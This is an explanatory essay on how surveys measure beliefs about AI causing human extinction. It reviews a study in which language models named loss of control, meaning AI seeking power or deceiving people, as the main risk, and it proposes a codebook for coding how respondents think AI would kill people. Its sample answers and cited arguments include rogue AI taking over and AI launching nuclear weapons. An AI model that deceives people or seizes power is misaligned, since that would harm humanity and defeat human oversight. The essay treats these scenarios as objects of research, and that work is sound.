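Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options, listed in random order, and briefly explain its answer.

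| Cause | What the option covered | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems that seek power, deceive people or pursue flawed goals | 88% |
| Competitive pressure | Armies and companies rushing to use unsafe AI | 10% |
| Organisational failure | Accidents, leaks and a poor safety culture | 1% |
| Malicious use | People using AI for bioterrorism, propaganda or surveillance | About 0% |

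The models also gave probabilities similar to one another's. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk doesn't treat the models as independent judges, since they probably reflect what people have written about AI and the choices developers made in training. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources.

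The public seems to see the danger differently from the models. When Quinnipiac made Americans choose, more were concerned about people misusing AI than about autonomous AI agents. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the Americans' more common choice resembles an answer that almost no model gave.

If respondents paste answers from these models, a survey could therefore overstate how many people expect AI to act on its own. Suppose 35% of the answers people write themselves describe loss of control and 50% describe malicious use, while pasted answers follow Kauk's results.

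| Share of answers pasted | Loss of control | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 50% |
| 1% | 36% | 50% |
| 9% | 40% | 46% |
| 34% | 53% | 33% |

If 9% of answers are pasted, the rate Asher and colleagues found on Prolific, the share for loss of control rises by five points but stays below the share for malicious use. Loss of control moves ahead once about 15% of answers are pasted. That rate is well above most of the direct evidence from Prolific, but far below what Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk.

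This calculation depends on an inference that nobody has tested in a survey about extinction. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, warns of "model-shaped distortions" in data that appear to come from people, but the warning is about online research in general. Kauk's models chose from a list. If they had answered in their own words, they might have described several causes or a different one. The question may also have steered them toward the option about losing control, because it mentioned permanent disempowerment, which is close to a definition of losing control.

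Kauk also gave every model equal weight, while most respondents presumably use one of a few popular chatbots. People who want help with wording may also tell the chatbot what they think first. Someone who types "terrorists make a virus with it, write that nicely" will get a polished answer about terrorists. That answer would still reflect the person's view, though it might sound more developed than the view was.

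The 88% figure also doesn't specify how people would die. Kauk published the models' explanations, which researchers could code for mechanisms, but the models wrote those explanations while also choosing from the list.

A better test would put the open-ended mechanism question to the most popular chatbots several hundred times, without answer options, and code the replies with the survey's codebook. Researchers would also need to record which respondents pasted their answers. If the pasted answers resembled the chatbots' replies much more than the typed ones did, the distortion would be real, and researchers could estimate its size by leaving the pasted answers out. They could also ask a random half of respondents not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Prolific, they suspected none of the 50 participants who received the request of using AI, compared with four of the 50 who didn't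 receive it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the request adds only one sentence to the survey.

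## Coding the route to extinction and counting answers that give none

No published poll seems to have asked the public how AI could cause human extinction and then coded the replies, though several surveys have come close. So the no-mechanism share, the share of people who expect or fear extinction from AI but don't say how it would kill anyone, is unmeasured.

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether Americans were more concerned about people using AI or about autonomous AI agents, which covers who would do the harm but not how. YouGov's August 2025 list of causes included "robots / artificial intelligence", but respondents who chose it did not have to explain how AI would do it. Even with 11 causes listed, 10% of Americans answered "don't know". An open-ended question about how AI could cause extinction would presumably leave many more people without an answer.

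*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, gives three wordings of the survey's extinction question. In two, respondents estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, either at any time or within 100 years. In the third, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which explains how the trouble would start but not how people would die.

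Researchers who saw the control wording gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the other two wordings. Loss of control is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so the narrower question should not have had the higher median. As in Tversky and Koehler's experiments, naming one route may have made the outcome seem more likely. People also tend to give round numbers, so a modest difference in opinion could have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

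*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) collected written answers from AI experts, but the experts were asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, so they mostly wrote about what they think other people get wrong.

### A codebook with four fields

A pollster who asked the missing question, how AI could cause human extinction, would need a codebook with a separate field for each part of the route. In the British survey, the coder had to file "AI starts a nuclear war" under either AI or nuclear weapons. Separate fields would let the coder record both and show which led to the other.

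| Field | What the coder looks for | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Who or what starts it | Human misuse; AI acting on its own; accident; gradual change |
| Reason | Why they do it, or why it happens | Malice; greed or rivalry; the AI's own goals; carelessness; other |
| Means | What would kill people | Nuclear weapons or other warfare; engineered disease; armed machines; loss of food, water or power; other |
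| End | How it ends | Extinction; loss of power; lesser harm |

Every field also needs a code for "not stated". Without the reasons, the codes in the table allow 60 different routes (4 starts × 5 means × 3 endings). Separate fields cover these with only 12 codes, while a single list would need 60, most of which would have hardly any answers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction between starting points and outcomes. Its starting points are autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and its outcomes are extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Competition fits better under "reason" in a codebook for short answers. If companies rush out an unsafe system that then kills people, rivalry explains why they released it, but the deaths begin with an accident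 or with the system acting on its own. The paper also argues that AI doesn't have to be conscious, hostile or intent on harm to cause a catastrophe. The reason field therefore can't be limited to motives.

One of the options that Kauk gave language models, "malicious use", covers several fields with a single code. Its definition included bioterrorism, "the deliberate dissemination of uncontrolled AI agents", and propaganda, censorship and surveillance. Bioterrorism is a means of killing people. Releasing uncontrolled agents begins with a person but continues with AI acting on its own, and propaganda needn't kill anyone. A coder using four separate fields would give all three the same start and record their differences in the other fields.

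"It launches the nukes" could describe a faulty warning system or an AI pursuing a goal. A workable rule is to use the accident code only when the respondent mentions a mistake, a fault or something similar. Coders should also record only routes that the respondent puts forward. One person in the follow-up by Rethink Priorities wrote that AI could take over the world only if someone gave it "a physical presence". That person raised the route in order to reject it, so it would be wrong to code the answer as a fear of armed robots.

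Coders shouldn't mark answers down for being unlikely, either. In an article for Scientific American, a researcher at RAND, a policy research organisation, argued that an AI that launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone. People are too numerous and spread out, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all of the planet's farmland. A respondent who writes "it launches the nukes" has still stated a means. Most people who give this answer have probably never considered whether a nuclear war would kill everyone.

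Researchers should calculate agreement between coders separately for each field, because a single kappa for the whole codebook would hide differences between fields. Two coders would probably agree almost every time on whether an answer mentions nuclear weapons, but much less often on whether an answer like "it all goes wrong" describes an accident.

### Ten answers coded

The table shows the codebook applied to ten short answers. Six are invented, including the one about a virus that Ruth gave at the start. The other four are extracts from published answers to different questions, coded as if they answered "How could AI cause human extinction?" A dash means "not stated".

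| Answer | Source | Start | Reason | Means | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will take over" | Invented | AI acting on its own | – | – | Loss of power |
| "Robots" | Invented | – | – | – | – |
| "Like Terminator" | Invented | – | – | – | – |
| "It launches the nukes" | Invented | AI acting on its own | – | Nuclear weapons | – |
| "Everyone loses their job" | Invented | Gradual change | – | – | Lesser harm |
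| "Somebody uses it to design a virus and it's everywhere before there's a vaccine" | Invented | Human misuse | – | Engineered disease | – |
| "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" | UCL survey of AI researchers | AI acting on its own | – | – | Extinction |
| "slow structural harms to society that accumulate" | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Gradual change | – | – | – |
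| "governments around the world using the tech on their own people" | Rethink Priorities | Human misuse | – | – | Lesser harm |
| "greed, war, market corruption and collapse in society" | YouGov's AI interviews | Human misuse | Greed | Warfare | Lesser harm |

The reason field is filled in least often, in one answer out of ten. People may not think to explain why an AI or a terrorist would want everyone dead unless the pollster asks. When IT Brew (2024) asked Katja Grace of AI Impacts how extinction might play out, she described free agents that develop their own objectives. Her answer gives a start and a reason, but she studies the subject professionally.

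The answer "Robots" has no entries. It names something that could do the killing, but the respondent doesn't say what the robots do, or whether people sent them or lost control of them. "Robots" could well mean armed machines, but it could also be another word for AI, which is how the Existential Risk Observatory's rule treats it.

A coder who has seen *The Terminator* could fill in every field for the answer "like Terminator" from memory, but the respondent may know much less of the plot. Leaving the fields empty and recording the film in a separate note avoids guessing.

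"Everyone loses their job" might be the start of a longer route to extinction, in which people without incomes can't buy food. It might also come from someone who misread the question or preferred to answer an easier one. A probe would distinguish these cases, but a coder who has only those four words has to code the answer as "lesser harm".

### Strict and lenient rules

Once the coder has filled in the fields, a rule determines which answers count as giving no mechanism. It excludes the three that end in a lesser harm, including one that mentions war, because they don't describe extinction. It keeps "It will take over" because people might describe a loss of power as a step towards extinction. That leaves seven answers.

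Under a strict rule, an answer must state a means by which people would die. The nuclear weapons and the virus pass, and the other five answers give no mechanism. Under a lenient rule, it is enough to name an actor or refer to a film. "Robots", "like Terminator" and "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" now pass too, and only "it will take over" and the slow structural harms still count as giving no mechanism. The strict rule therefore finds five no-mechanism answers in these ten, and the lenient rule finds two. (The answers illustrate the codes, so these numbers don't suggest anything about the public.)

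The lenient rule makes some odd distinctions. "Rogue AI taking over" passes because "rogue AI" is an actor, while "it will take over" fails because "it" only repeats the AI in the question. Neither answer gives any information about how people would die. People with the same thought could be coded differently depending on whether they wrote "it", "the AI" or "evil robots".

The strict rule has the opposite weakness, because it groups someone who pictures a whole film with someone who pictures nothing. It is still the better choice for the main figure, since a mechanism is a stated means. Publishing both counts would also show how many people have an actor or a story in mind without a means.

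### Blank answers and the base

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how AI could cause human extinction, and 180 leave the answer blank, which is the average rate for open-ended questions on Pew's panel. Among the 820 who answer, 246 name a mechanism, 328 give none under the strict rule, and 246 describe a lesser harm, deny that AI could cause extinction or write something irrelevant. Only 200 of the 328 give no mechanism under the lenient rule, because the other 128 name an actor or a film.

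| What the pollster reports | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| No-mechanism answers, as a share of everyone asked | 33% | 20% |
| No-mechanism answers, as a share of everyone who wrote something | 40% | 24% |
| No-mechanism answers and blanks, as a share of everyone asked | 51% | 38% |
| No-mechanism answers, as a share of answers that describe extinction | 57% | 35% |

All eight percentages come from the same 1,000 people. The pollster could report the share giving no mechanism as one in five, using the first base and the lenient rule, or as well over half, using the last base and the strict rule. The margin of error on the 40% is only about 3 points, so the choice of rule and base matters far more than sampling error.

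The 40% is the most useful single figure because it covers everyone who wrote an answer. The 51% includes every blank as an answer with no mechanism. Some people leave a question blank because they have no idea what to write, but others are in a hurry or dislike typing on a phone. The 33% leaves blanks out of the count but keeps them in the base, which is equivalent to assuming that everyone who left a blank had a mechanism in mind. UCL left blanks out of its base and Pew included them, so a reader has to check how blanks were handled before comparing two surveys.

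Counting blanks as no-mechanism answers also makes the result depend on how many people skip the question. Pew's rates of blanks ranged from 3% to 52%, and were higher for harder questions. If 40% of the written answers gave no mechanism in both cases, the combined figure would be 42% with the lowest rate of blanks and 71% with the highest, so making the question more tiring could by itself raise the figure by 29 points.

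The base can also be wrong when respondents see different questions. AI Impacts shows most of its questions to a random 5% to 50% of participants. Only about a quarter answered the extinction question with the 100-year limit. The rest answered one of the other two wordings, so it would be wrong to count them as having skipped the question. On average, people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, but that figure excludes free-response questions, so it doesn't show how many researchers would skip a question about mechanisms.

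Some pollsters might ask about the mechanism only if people think extinction is likely. In the June 2026 poll reported by Jain, 27% of registered voters thought so. If 40% of that group gave no mechanism, about 11% of all registered voters would think extinction is likely without being able to say how it would happen.

### Can people believe in something they can't explain?

People who give no mechanism may have no real belief that AI could end humanity, and may be repeating something they heard without having thought it through. Jain's poll gives this interpretation some support, since most of the voters who thought extinction was likely didn't include AI in their top two issues. A mechanism can matter to belief. For example, one person who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement didn't understand why AI would want people extinct, "or how it could possibly achieve it without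 a physical body". Someone who believed in the danger might change their mind on noticing the same gap.

In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied what happens when people notice such gaps. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to explain step by step how some of them worked and rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, because trying to explain a device made people realise that they didn't know how it worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was smaller for the plots of films, as people can usually judge fairly well whether they know a plot.

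People who answer "like Terminator" may know the story from the films and mistake that for knowing how a real AI could kill everyone.

But the experiments were about understanding, and people who couldn't explain a zip still believed that zips work because they had used them thousands of times. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so a person who can't explain how AI would cause it has much less other evidence that it could. Political policies are a closer comparison, because people often support or oppose them without having seen them in operation.

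Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers and colleagues tested this in 2013. They asked Americans for their positions on policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then asked them to explain step by step how the policies would work. People rated their own understanding lower afterwards, and their positions became more moderate. Listing reasons for a position did not moderate it. If the same were true of AI, asking people how it would kill everyone might weaken the belief of those who couldn't answer.

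Later replications cast doubt on the second half of that result. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three preregistered replications (ones whose plans were published in advance) with about 1,000 people in total. As before, explaining a policy lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it, but their positions did not become more moderate. People can evidently discover that they don't understand something and keep the same opinion about it, so the belief doesn't seem to depend on the explanation. This makes the "no real belief" interpretation harder to defend.

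Nobody seems to have run this experiment on extinction from AI, and existing theories suggest different results. Support theory implies that someone who comes up with a mechanism, such as a virus or a nuclear launch, will consider extinction more likely than before. Someone who tries and fails to come up with one might consider extinction less likely if Fernbach and colleagues were right, but not if the replications are a better guide. A pollster could ask everyone for a probability, have a random half explain how extinction would happen and the other half list reasons for their number, and then ask for the probability again. Among those asked to explain, increases for people who gave a mechanism could cancel out decreases for people who didn't, so the pollster should report the average change for each of these groups separately.

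### Answers that took too little effort

Many answers that give no mechanism may come from people who could have named one but didn't bother. A participant earning 30 pence for two minutes' work has little reason to write more than "it takes over". In written explanations, people also leave out whatever seems obvious to them, as Dewitt and colleagues warn.

The layout of the question affects how much people write. Jolene Smyth, Don Dillman and colleagues tested this in three web surveys of students at Washington State University and published the results in 2009. A larger answer box made little difference to students who responded early, but substantially improved the answers of those who responded late. Introductions that clarified the question or encouraged people to answer it well improved the answers of both groups. Keusch's experiments with brand names suggest that several small boxes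 would also produce more ideas.

Researchers could use the same method to estimate how many no-mechanism answers are due to low effort. They could give a random half of the sample an extra instruction, such as "Please say what would actually happen to people, in as much detail as you can." If the strict share fell from 40% to 30%, about a quarter of the no-mechanism answers would have come from people who could give a means with a little encouragement. Some of them would have invented one on the spot, so at most a quarter would have come from people who already had one in mind.

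Even people who talk at length leave out steps in their arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. Of the 1,943 conclusions it found, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. A no-mechanism answer such as "AI will wipe us out" has the same gap as many of these experts' arguments, because it gives a forecast and leaves out the causal claim about how it would happen.

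The software had to infer the unstated premises, on the assumption that each speaker was coherent. Two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. A different model might identify more or fewer gaps, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between forecasts and causal claims.

Koçak and colleagues' published examples include an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. Its eight premises include that AI systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, and that an existential mistake allows no second chance, but none describes how anyone would die. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, mentions bioweapons, but in a list of risks he considers overstated. A strict coder looking for a means of extinction would therefore find one in LeCun's argument but not in Yampolskiy's. Yampolskiy didn't need to describe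 the deaths because he was arguing about control, and a member of the public who writes "we won't be able to control it" might also be arguing about control.

### Relying on experts

People hold many beliefs about cause and effect that they can't explain. In the Pittsburgh interviews, few people named carbon dioxide unprompted as a cause of climate change. Others who thought the climate was changing were still right, mostly because they had learned it from people who knew more. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction may likewise have accepted that conclusion after reading that leading researchers had signed a statement about it.

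Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found in 2016 that people treat other people's knowledge partly as their own. They told participants about invented natural phenomena, such as a newly discovered rock that glows. Participants rated their understanding higher if they had heard that scientists could explain the phenomenon, even though they weren't told the explanation. Hearing that experts worry about AI could likewise make people feel that they know how AI would cause extinction.

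Deferring to AI experts is riskier than deferring to climate scientists, because AI experts are so divided about extinction. It may still be reasonable for someone with no better source of information, but the reliability of their belief depends on which expert they choose.

A respondent might write "the people who build it are scared of it". This gives a reason to believe in the danger but doesn't describe any part of the route to extinction, so it belongs in a separate field for grounds. Counting the answers that mention experts but give no mechanism would give a minimum for how many respondents rely on expert opinion.

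### Expecting to lose to a stronger opponent

Some people argue that nobody should expect to know how AI would cause extinction. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. Anyone who could predict the grandmaster's moves could play as well as the grandmaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, a respondent who writes "it'll be much cleverer than us, so we'd lose" has given a complete answer, and there is no reason to ask for the means.

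The argument shows that a belief can be reasonable without a mechanism. But the beginner knows that the grandmaster is trying to win, what counts as winning and how thousands of similar games have ended. None of this is established for AI. A person who uses the argument needs separate reasons to think that AI will be much more capable than people, that it will work against them, and that losing would mean extinction rather than just a loss of power. A mechanism would help support the last of these claims by explaining why nobody survived.

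The argument also applies only when AI acts on its own. It doesn't support a fear that terrorists will use AI, since terrorists aren't smarter than everyone else and investigators can study what they might do.

A codebook could include a code in the means field for "says the means can't be known". This would separate people who have considered the question and think it has no answer from those who stopped at "it will take over". The strict rule should still count both groups as giving no mechanism, because neither states a means, but the pollster could report the size of the first group. If that group made up most of the no-mechanism answers, the "no real belief" interpretation would look much weaker.

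### Researchers who gave a number without a mechanism

Surveys of experts have drawn the same complaint. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and doubted that most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis. According to Scientific American, the survey didn't ask them to back up their predictions.

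Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Defending the survey later, AI Impacts added that guessing is unavoidable. It argued that governments deciding whether to regulate a technology already rely on a guess about what it will do, and that a large number of fairly well-informed guesses is often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

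That defends asking for a probability, but it doesn't explain why the survey couldn't also ask how extinction would happen. Naming a mechanism in the question, as van Erven's complaint might suggest, would be a poor solution. The answers would cover only that mechanism, and naming it could make extinction seem more likely, as the control wording may have done. An open-ended question after the probability would avoid both problems. A researcher who had answered 5% could then write "an engineered pandemic", "I don't know" or "it would find a way that we can't predict", and readers would know what the 5% was based on.

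AI Impacts also asks researchers how much they have thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal". Pollsters could ask the public the same question to help interpret answers that give no mechanism. If most of those answers came from people who couldn't remember thinking about the subject, many of those people had probably formed an opinion during the survey. If such answers were just as common among people who had thought about it a great deal, a lack of thought would not explain them.
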